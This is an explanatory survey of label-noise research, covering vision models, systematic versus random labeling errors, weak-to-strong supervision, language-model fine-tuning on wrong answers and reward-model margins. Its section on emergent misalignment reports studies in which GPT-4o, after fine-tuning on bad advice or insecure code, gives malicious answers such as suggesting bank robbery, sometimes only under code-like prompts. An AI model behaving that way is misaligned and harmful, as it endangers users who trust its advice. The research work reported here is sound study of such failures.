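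### Pretrained vision models

A pretrained model has already learned useful visual features, so it needs fewer correct labels for a new task. *Pre-Train To Gain* (Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth, 2025) compared three starting points for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10: random weights, weights trained on ImageNet's labels, and weights pretrained on the CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR. SimCLR uses no labels and trains a network to represent two altered versions of one image similarly and different images differently. All three networks then had ten epochs of ordinary training on the noisy labels.

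| Noise rate | Random weights | ImageNet weights | SimCLR on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Both kinds of pretraining helped at every noise rate. At 80% noise, the ImageNet weights were only about 6 points better than random ones, while SimCLR was 30 points better. A likely reason is that SimCLR had already learned to group these images before it saw a wrong label. Training also lasted only ten epochs, which left little time for memorization. In a longer run on CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, the SimCLR network still overfitted, but more slowly than one started from random weights.

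Freezing the pretrained model can reduce the damage further, because training then changes only a small classifier on top and the wrong labels can't distort the visual features. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) tested this with DINOv2, a model pretrained on a very large collection of unlabeled images. As symmetric noise on CIFAR images increased, the accuracy of a linear classifier on DINOv2's features barely changed, while a 50-layer ResNet trained in full got steadily worse.

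Szczecina and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of DINOv2 with training only a linear classifier on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes. With clean labels, full fine-tuning gave 96.8% accuracy and the linear classifier gave 94.4%. At 40% noise, full fine-tuning had lost about twice as much accuracy but was still slightly ahead, at 92.9% to 92.6%.

Frozen features don't always protect a classifier from label noise. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained a small two-layer network on DINOv2's frozen features for two medical tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

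| Noise rate | BloodMNIST (blood cells) | ISIC2019 (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.5% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 92.9% | 53.9% |
| 40% | 89.4% | 45.4% |

On the blood cell images, most of this drop in accuracy came from the small network fitting wrong labels. With the same features, a training method that keeps a network close to its early predictions maintained 97.3% accuracy at 40% label noise.

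On the skin lesions, even a simpler classifier, a single linear layer, fell from 62.2% with clean labels to 40.9% at 40% noise. Uneven class sizes probably contribute to this drop. ISIC2019 has 12,875 images of ordinary moles and only 239 of dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. With 40% symmetric noise, about 140 dermatofibroma images keep their label, while about 1,400 images of other conditions receive it. About nine tenths of the images labeled dermatofibroma are then mislabeled, even though the noise rate is the same for every image.

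The pretrained model that is most accurate with clean labels may not be the most noise-tolerant. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, compared DINOv2, DINOv3 and ImageNet weights on seven sets of chest X-rays. DINOv3 was generally the best on high-resolution X-rays of adults. Many of the datasets' original labels came from software that reads doctors' reports, so DINOv3 might have done better because it was more tolerant of label errors. After corrupting up to 40% of the labels, they concluded that noise tolerance was not enough to explain its advantage.

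Some pretrained models can classify images before they see a single labeled example. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, does this by comparing an image with the names of the possible classes. Noisy labels are then worth using only if they improve on that starting accuracy. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures this for prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP frozen and learns a short sequence of numbers to go with each class name. These are the results with cross-entropy and symmetric noise on four of its nine datasets:

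| Dataset | No training | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.9% | 93.1% | 90.8% | 76.0% |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 81.4% | 91.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 24.4% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 12.3% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 65.3% | 71.6% | 61.8% | 40.5% |

CLIP is initially poor at recognizing land use in satellite images, and training it on EuroSAT helps a great deal even when 80% of the labels are wrong. On Stanford Cars, training with 60% noise leaves the model less accurate than it was before. These results are averages over the last five of 50 epochs, so training might still help at higher noise rates if it were stopped earlier.

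## Why do systematic errors cost more than random ones?

Systematic errors do more harm than random ones because a model can learn to repeat them. Random errors are spread across all kinds of examples, so the correct label usually remains the most common one among similar inputs. When errors depend on something the model can detect, such as the length of a text or the blurriness of a picture, the wrong label can become the most common one among inputs with that feature. The model then learns the wrong answer for those inputs, and extra data reinforces it.

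### A worked example

Suppose a film site trains a classifier to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and 20% of its reviews are long. One team of annotators gets a random 20% of the labels wrong. A second team labels every short review correctly but skims the long ones and gets all of them wrong. Both sets of labels have a noise rate of 20%.

Now let the classifier take a majority vote among the training reviews most similar in content and length. Its accuracy, judged against the correct labels, depends on how many similar reviews it has:

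| Similar training reviews | Random errors | Every long review wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 80% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |

More data averages out random errors but not systematic ones. With only one similar review, there is nothing to average, so both kinds of error do equal harm.

The systematic errors do lasting damage only if the classifier uses length. If it grouped reviews by content alone, about 80% of the labels in each group would be correct, and with enough data the majority label would always be right. But training favors using length, because a classifier that ignores it matches 80% of the second team's labels, while one that reverses its answer for long reviews matches all of them.

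Held-out labels from the same team would not reveal the problem, because the reversing classifier would score 100% on them and the correct one 80%. Early stopping on noisy held-out labels, which works for symmetric noise, would therefore select the wrong version. Annotators who always prefer the longer reply, or an answer key that is wrong on one type of problem, could mislead a model in the same way.

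With two classes and plenty of data, a classifier gives the wrong answer wherever more than half of the labels are wrong. If annotators mislabel 40% of the long reviews, the classifier still learns the correct label, but if they mislabel 51%, it eventually learns the wrong one, just as if they had mislabeled all of them. Mislabeling every long review therefore does less damage than spreading the same number of errors over slightly more than half of a larger group. A noise rate of ε could reverse the answer for almost 2ε of all inputs, or nearly 40% of them at a noise rate of 20%.

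### Tipping points

With more than two classes, the limit depends on how many wrong labels share the errors. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call this number the spread, s. If a class's errors go equally to s other classes, each wrong label has probability ε/s, and the correct label stays the most common one as long as 1 − ε > ε/s, which means

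ε < s/(s + 1).

Symmetric noise has the largest possible spread, K − 1, which gives the limit of (K − 1)/K from earlier. Confusable-pair noise has a spread of one, so its limit is 50% however many classes there are.

Oyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by moving labels to the one, two or five classes that looked most similar. These are the accuracies of a 32-layer ResNet trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels to limit overfitting:

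| Noise rate | One wrong class (limit 50%) | Two wrong classes (limit 67%) | Five wrong classes (limit 83%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| 40% | 77.8% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| 60% | 12.3% | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 28.2% |

At 20% noise, concentrating the errors made no difference. At 60%, accuracy collapsed only where the noise rate exceeded its limit. Two of the results at 80% noise were below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned the wrong labels as if they were right.

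The same limit explains why Rolnick and colleagues saw little harm from structured noise on MNIST, where the correct label remained the most common one until the most extreme setting. The noise reduced its lead over the most common wrong label, which increases the number of examples training requires, but their training set had plenty. The errors also depended only on the true digit, so no recognizable group of pictures within a class had worse labels than the rest. Priebe and colleagues' theorem covers only symmetric noise. For other kinds, they conjecture that methods that estimate the pattern of errors from the data will do better than methods that ignore it.

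Class-level error rates don't show where errors fall within a class. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network to tell apart artificial classes, each a cloud of points on a plane. Errors on typical points, far from the border with another class, did the most damage and clearly lowered accuracy at noise rates of 10% and 20%. A cluster of errors deep inside a class creates a new border, while errors near an existing border can only shift it. The difference seemed to shrink with more classes.

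The CIFAR-10 experiments also tested errors whose probability depended on what each picture looked like. With mixup, 40% noise and two wrong classes, accuracy was 78.3%, eight points lower than when errors depended only on the class. But at 60% noise with one wrong class, accuracy was 41.8%, compared with 12.3% for errors that depended only on the class. This is probably because error rates now varied within each class, so some groups of pictures were over the limit when the average was below it, and others were under the limit when the average was above it.

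### Errors that a language model can imitate

Labels written by a weak model contain systematic errors because the model tends to fail on particular kinds of questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

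One experiment held the accuracy of the labels fixed and varied how easily a model could imitate the errors. It used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and represented each question by the numbers a language model computes internally when reading it. A linear classifier that used only some of these numbers learned from 10,000 correctly labeled questions and then labeled 13,000 more. A second linear classifier, the student, learned from those 13,000 labels using all the numbers, so it could reproduce the first classifier's errors exactly.

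Burns and colleagues trained a student model on labels from another classifier, and the student was hardly more accurate than that classifier. On new questions, the two agreed more often than the classifier was correct, which means the student had learned some of its errors. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the classifier's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, they added random flips to the classifier's labels, and the student's accuracy ended close to the classifier's because it averaged out the random flips but kept the errors it could imitate.

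The errors of a real weak model usually fall between these extremes. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a network from 2012, to label ImageNet pictures, and 43% of its labels were wrong. A linear classifier trained on these labels, using features from the newer vision model DINO, reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It therefore recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's 56.6% accuracy and the result with correct labels, a measure the paper calls "performance gap recovered".

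The next experiment compared six error patterns on two-way language tasks, all with the same error rate as a weak model:

- the weak model's own errors
- flips on random examples
- flips on the longest examples
- flips on the shortest examples
- flips on the examples where a strong model, trained on correct labels, was least confident
- flips on the examples that this strong model got right with the most confidence

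The share of the gap recovered differed widely between the patterns, although the number of wrong labels was the same. The student often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when they were the weak model's errors, it often improved at first and then started to copy them. Copying started much sooner when the errors fell on the longest examples, as in the film-review case.

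Burns and colleagues made the weak model's labels trivial to imitate by adding its answer to every prompt, as either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". With this hint, the student recovered an average of 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% without it. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions raised recovery to about 80% without the hint, but only to about 5% with it.

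In the main experiments, the strongest students copied fewer of the weak model's errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues cautioned that this may not last, because future models could be much better at predicting human errors than these students were at predicting a small language model's errors.

### Confusable labels in text classification

More recently, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compared confusable-pair and symmetric noise directly by fine-tuning Laya, a text model with about 395 million weights. Laya reads a message and a multiple-choice question, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each answer a probability. A large language model wrote the 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages, along with their correct answers.

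For the confusable-pair noise, Khan and Misri replaced a label with the wrong answer that cleanly trained models found most plausible on average. Questions about logging in, for example, all received the label for password problems. They also trained a much simpler classifier, based on counts of words and letter sequences, on the same corrupted labels. With clean labels, Laya scored 86.9% and the simpler classifier 85.9%. The table gives the accuracy that each lost, in percentage points:

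| Noise | Laya | Simpler classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% symmetric | 0.2 | about 3 |
| 20% symmetric | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 40% symmetric | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| 20% confusable-pair | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| 40% confusable-pair | not tested | 35.1 |

For Laya, 20% confusable-pair noise hurt performance more than twice as much as 20% symmetric noise, and almost as much as 40% symmetric noise. The simpler classifier's steep drop in performance at 40% confusable-pair noise is consistent with a limit of 50%, since at 40% the correct label is only slightly more common than the wrong one.

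Khan and Misri also estimated that, with 20% symmetric noise, the 2,818 messages gave the same accuracy as about 1,100 clean ones, or 39% as many. With confusable-pair noise, they gave the same accuracy as about 455 clean ones, or 16%. The 39% is close to the 36% that the factor (1 − 2ε)² gives for two-way labels, though many of these questions had more than two answers. Both estimates come from single training runs.

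Random errors did less damage with more data, as expected if they average out. With 20% symmetric noise, Laya lost 5.6 points using half the messages and 3.4 using all of them. There was no confusable-pair run at the smaller size, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss from confusable-pair noise shrinks more slowly as data increases.

Laya was four points less accurate with 20% confusable-pair noise than with 20% symmetric noise, but the average probability it gave its chosen answer was nearly the same, at about 72% and 71% respectively. Checking only its confidence would therefore have missed the difference between the two kinds of noise.

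These results come from synthetic data and one text model, with a single training run for each noise setting. The measured loss of 0.2 points at 10% noise could reflect a true loss as large as 1.7 points. Khan and Misri also used the test messages to find the most confusable answers, which may exaggerate the gap. They did not test errors that all go to one arbitrary wrong answer, so the damage could come from concentrating the errors, choosing a confusable answer, or both. On MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues found that errors favoring confusable digits did no more harm than errors favoring other digits, which suggests that confusability itself adds little.

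Language models' labeling errors may also be partly systematic. When Khan and Misri had a language model from a different family label the test messages, it disagreed with 3.5% of the original labels. On the multiple-choice questions, it chose the confusable answer in 16 of its 33 disagreements (48%), compared with the 27% expected from choosing a wrong answer at random. This suggests a pattern, but 33 cases is a small sample. Interpolating between their runs, Khan and Misri estimate that a 3.5% error rate would lower Laya's score by 0.1 points if the errors were symmetric and by 1.3 points if every wrong label were the confusable answer.

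### When random errors cost just as much

Random errors do less damage than systematic ones unless the network memorizes its labels. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, trained ordinary networks on labels with random errors and on labels with systematic errors, where all the mislabeled examples in a class got the same wrong label. With about 3,000 MNIST training images, accuracy was nearly the same for both at a noise rate of 10%. At 30%, the network scored 91.2% with random errors and 80.7% with systematic ones. It took 70% random noise to do about as much damage as 30% systematic noise.

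On CIFAR-10, however, 30% noise gave 73.6% accuracy with random errors and 73.5% with systematic ones. Memorization probably explains this, since both figures are close to the 70% that a classifier would get by copying the label of the most similar training image. Copying lowers accuracy equally whether the wrong labels are random or systematic, as in the first row of the film-review table. When Oyen and colleagues used mixup, which discourages memorization, spreading the errors over five classes instead of one raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven points at 40% noise.

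Shen and Sanghavi's result also means that when random and systematic errors do similar damage, the network may be failing to average out the random ones rather than withstanding the systematic ones.

### Human errors on images

Human labeling errors do more damage than simulated errors that confuse the same classes at the same rates. Wei and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on the labels that paid workers had given to CIFAR images, then on simulated labels with the same class-to-class error rates. Trucks were labeled as automobiles equally often in both sets, for example, and the sets differed only in which images had the wrong label. With clean labels, the network scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

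| Labels | Noise rate | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | about 18% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong if any worker was wrong | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

At a noise rate of 9%, the simulated errors lowered accuracy by less than one point and the human errors lowered it by five. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to people mislabeling ambiguous or misleading pictures, which makes the errors easier for a network to learn. The 40% set for CIFAR-10 exaggerates the problem by design, but the gap is also clear in the sets that reflect ordinary labeling.

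The gap was small on CIFAR-100, possibly because the class-level errors were already severe. Workers usually confused a class with fewer than four others, and for some classes, such as "shrew" and "streetcar", the most common label was wrong. Simulated noise with the same error rates also makes a wrong label the most common one in those classes. Some apparent errors were also reasonable alternatives. For example, a picture of a man holding a flatfish is officially labeled "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

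Some training methods can close most of the accuracy gap between human and simulated label errors. With DivideMix, which replaces suspect labels with the model's own predictions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.44 points lower for human errors than for simulated ones. With a method that keeps the network close to its early predictions, human errors did slightly less harm than simulated ones. So networks can often recover from human errors on images, even though they reproduce many of them under standard training.

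Text data shows a similar difference. Khan and Misri cite NoiseBench, a 2024 benchmark for finding names in text, on which real labeling errors by experts, crowd workers and software were considerably harder to handle than simulated ones.

### Mislabeled images from the web

Web searches also produce systematic errors, but these are often less harmful than random flips. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected images with Google searches for class names and paid people to check the results. They then replaced part of a clean training set with wrong results, such as a picture of a fly from a search for "ladybug". For comparison, they flipped the same share of labels at random.

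They used two datasets, Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. They also trained the same type of network both from scratch and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the highest accuracy during training, averaged over ten noise rates from 0% to 80%:

| Dataset and starting point | Random flips | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
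| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the web errors did less harm because the wrong images still resembled the right ones. A fly shares some features with a ladybug, whereas a random flip might label a bus as a ladybug. Many of the wrong images also belonged to none of the dataset's classes. A network that learns to call flies ladybugs loses no accuracy on a test set without flies. Rolnick and colleagues similarly found that images from outside the intended classes did about half as much harm as mislabeled images from within them.

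Whether web errors do little harm therefore depends on where people use the model. On a site where users upload pictures of all kinds of insects, the same network could make many mistakes that the benchmark doesn't test for. Web searches can also confuse two classes that are both in the test set, such as the Honda Civic and the Honda Accord, which look much alike from the side but rarely from the front.

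Early stopping helped less with web errors than with random flips, because accuracy fell much less after its peak. On Stanford Cars, it barely fell at all. Jiang and colleagues infer from this that networks may not learn the general pattern first when the errors come from the web. Another possibility is that networks do memorize the mislabeled web images, but this barely changes their answers on the test images.

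## What happens when a language model is fine-tuned on wrong answers?

Like an image classifier, a language model can learn a task from data with many wrong answers. But wrong answers can also change how the model behaves on unrelated questions, sometimes when they make up a quarter of the training data or less.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on prompts and answers, so that it learns to predict each word of an answer from the words before it. A wrong answer is usually still partly right. Bad advice about a headache is grammatical, addresses the headache and may contain several true sentences, whereas a truck labeled "frog" teaches a classifier nothing correct. The model has also already learned a lot before fine-tuning begins. On some tasks it only has to learn the form of the answers, and on others it already gets almost everything right, so fine-tuning has little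 to add. Fine-tuning sets are often small too. Several of the experiments below used about 6,000 examples and trained on each one once, which leaves little chance to memorize individual errors.

### Answers replaced at random

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares three language models: GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). Each learned to classify reviews as positive or negative, to answer questions about a passage and to translate English into French. The researchers added label noise by reversing a review's label, or by replacing an answer or translation with an unrelated one from the dataset. The table gives accuracy for reviews, and scores out of 100 for how closely the models' answers and translations matched the correct ones.

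| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
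| Translation, GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

On average, 20% noise lowered scores by about 7% relative to training on clean data, and 40% noise lowered them by 21%. The individual scores are less reliable than the averages. Llama-2 did far worse on questions at 30% noise than at 40%, and it classified reviews slightly better at 30% noise than with clean data, so chance differences between training runs are probably large.

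Errors in the prompts were much less harmful. The researchers also put typos into about 10% of the words in a prompt, or grammatical mistakes into about 15%, and corrupted the same shares of examples as before. Neither kind of error lowered any score by more than about two points.

The two larger models translated almost as well after training with 40% noise as with none, probably because the wrong translations were unrelated French sentences with no shared pattern for a model to learn. A reversed review label, by contrast, always gives the same wrong answer, and 40% is close to the 50% noise rate at which two-class labels carry no information. After training with 40% noise, Qwen2 classified reviews less accurately than it had before fine-tuning.

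Training fewer weights did not help here, although Kim and colleagues found that it usually does. With 40% of review labels reversed, GPT-2 scored 75.5% when all its weights were trained and 73.9% when only low-rank adapters were trained.

### Flawed reasoning

Developers often teach a model to reason step by step by fine-tuning it on worked solutions from another model. They usually discard solutions that end in a wrong answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether discarding them matters. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then fine-tuned some models on the 22,222 solutions with a right answer and others on the 25,778 with a wrong one. On five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on solutions with wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as the others and improved 94.7% as much from fine-tuning.

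The models had not simply memorized the wrong answers. One model improved by 21.5 points on the training problems themselves after training on wrong solutions, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned how to work through a problem, which they can still learn from a solution with an arithmetic error. Adding wrong solutions also helped when correct ones were scarce. A smaller model averaged 20.4% after training on 512 correct solutions, and 26.4% when the researchers added five wrong solutions for each correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

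Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss from wrong answers in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on about 4,600 solutions, which raised its average on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. The same number of solutions with wrong answers raised it to only 63.1%, about two thirds of the first gain.

Li and colleagues then replaced some of the digits in the correct solutions with random ones. Accuracy was still 62.0% with 70% of the digits replaced, but fell to 2.7% with all of them replaced. This fits the rule for random label noise. A random digit is right one time in ten, so with 70% replaced, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time, compared with 7% for each wrong digit. With all of them replaced, every digit is equally likely. Shuffling two thirds of the reasoning steps did more harm than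 replacing 70% of the digits. Accuracy was 57.2%, hardly better than before fine-tuning.

A solution can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one example from Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, a model correctly counts four horses in a picture by missing one and inventing another. Lu and colleagues call such solutions false positives. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B, which handles images and text, on 50,000 solutions of which 0% to 30% were false positives:

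| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (general image questions) | 64.1 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| HRBench8K (high-resolution images) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 76.8 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| We-Math (visual mathematics) | 59.1 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 61.3 | 61.3 |

Mathematics scores fell by less than two points, but fine-tuning had raised them only a little. Training with 30% false positives erased almost all of the gain on MathVista and nearly half of the gain on We-Math.

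### Wrong advice

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were wrong. Some sets contained obvious errors and others subtle ones, except in code, where all the errors were obvious. A language model then graded answers to 100 new questions in each domain. The table shows roughly what percentage of answers it graded as poor or dangerous after training on obvious errors:

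| Share of training answers wrong | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |

These results contradict the paper's best-known claim, made in its abstract, that 10–25% incorrect data will "dramatically degrade domain performance". The table shows almost no increase in bad answers at those levels, and the results section describes the effects as insignificant.

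The number of answers graded "excellent" did fall sharply. In finance, it dropped from 89 for the untuned model to 16 with 10% wrong data. But it was 14 with 25% wrong data and 17 with 50%, so the errors probably did not cause the drop. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o to answer in a plainer style that the grader scored lower. Ouyang and colleagues could have settled this by fine-tuning a model on entirely correct answers, but they used the untuned GPT-4o as their "100% correct" comparison instead.

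Fine-tuning on subtle errors led to fewer badly graded answers than fine-tuning on obvious ones. With 75% of the finance data wrong, about 6% of answers were graded poor or dangerous when the errors were subtle, compared with 58% when they were obvious. The grader may have missed some of the subtle mistakes.

To measure misalignment, Ouyang and colleagues asked questions unrelated to the training topic and had a language model rate the answers from 1 (good) to 5 (evil). The "evil rate" is the share of answers rated 4 or 5. It was 0% for the untuned model and for finance models trained on up to 50% wrong data. At 75% wrong data, the rate was 9.5% for obvious errors and 5.0% for subtle ones. At 90%, it was 22.5% for obvious errors and 38.9% for subtle ones. The code models never gave an answer rated 4 or 5.

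### Misbehavior outside the task

Betley and colleagues discovered this spillover in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training on incorrect answers in eight other domains, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers in the same domains had no such effect. The researchers used 44 test prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

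They then varied the share of wrong answers in a dataset of 6,000. The lowest shares at which misalignment appeared in their tests were 25% subtly wrong answers for health and 75% insecure answers for code. They caution that smaller shares could still do harm.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components, and found a component that is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" component made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The component's activity increased substantially when only 5% of the code or health data was wrong, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

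A score of zero can also mean that the test left out the prompts that trigger misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code, and some misalignment appeared with only 5%.

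The overall share of wrong answers matters less here than the share on one kind of prompt. Only 20% of the dataset was insecure code, but all of the code in it was insecure. The film-review classifier that reverses its answer for long reviews has similarly learned to give wrong answers on one kind of input. Wang and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with secure code, so their model was also trained on good answers to similar requests. This may be why they needed a much larger share of insecure code to see misalignment.

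In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and 28.5% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. Deleting half of the bad advice lowered this only to 26.3%, since all the medical answers that remained were still bad. Correcting the same half, so that half of the medical answers were good, lowered it to 14.1%. The rate also fell, to 22.7%, when Epifano kept all the bad advice and added carefully written answers about subjects such as bicycles and home repair, so the share of bad answers within one topic doesn't fully explain the misalignment.

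The exact thresholds probably depend on the details of each experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of training examples from advice to code, without changing their content, sharply lowered misalignment. Apparent cures can be just as sensitive to these details. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment with 120 examples of secure code, but Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger it with code-like prompts after training on 10,000 harmless chat examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), an apparently rapid recovery came largely from differences in the length of the training answers.

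### Are language models less tolerant than classifiers?

These results seem to conflict with those for image classifiers, which can tolerate far more than 25% wrong labels. Part of the difference is that the errors in classifier experiments are usually random, while bad advice is consistently bad. A model can fit thousands of harmful medical answers by learning to be careless or malicious, which can then affect its answers to any question. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a language model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it.

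Consistent errors also do more damage than random ones within a task, as Khan and Misri found with confusable labels. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar result for models that write out their answers. On problems with long numbers, a model still performed well when up to 80% of its training answers were random wrong ones, but training on its own mistakes did more harm than training on random ones at the same error rate.

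How a model chooses its answer probably matters too. A classifier outputs the most likely label, so a minority of wrong labels need not affect its answer. Ouyang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the most likely word at each step. Bad answers became common only once at least half of the training answers were wrong, much as they would for a classifier. Dubiński and colleagues, like Epifano, instead had the model choose each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Under this method, a model that has learned to give bad advice a quarter of the time will sometimes give it, even though good advice is more likely.

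As with CLIP, noisy data helps a model less when the model is already accurate. The untuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 96–100% of Ouyang and colleagues' questions, so fine-tuning could hardly improve its answers. This can explain why noisy fine-tuning doesn't improve on the original model, but not why it produces malicious answers.

Accuracy tests can miss that kind of damage. Epifano gave 17 of his fine-tuned models a multiple-choice medical exam, and all scored within 0.31 percentage points of the original model. When the models wrote medical advice, a language-model judge rated the original's answers 93 out of 100 on average, and those of the models trained on the uncorrected mixture between 36 and 40.

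## What do flipped preferences do to a reward model?

Random flips shrink a reward model's margins, the gaps between the scores it gives the two responses in a pair, long before they change which response scores higher. With 30% of the training labels flipped, most reward models still rank held-out pairs much better than chance, but their margins are far smaller. Published results also tend to make reward models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right.

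### Smaller margins, same order

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and each label then has a probability ε of being flipped. A label favors A if A won and the label survived, or if B won and the label was flipped. The probability that it favors A is therefore

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If each preference label has a probability ε of being flipped, the expected share of labels favoring a response moves toward 50%, and its distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. As long as ε is below 50%, the response that most people prefer is still expected to get most of the labels.

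Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward margin that best fits a preference probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If 90% of people prefer A, the margin is 2.20. If 30% of labels are then flipped, 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66% of labels favor A, and the margin falls to ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66. The table gives the fitted margin for four levels of agreement.

| People who prefer A | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
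|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
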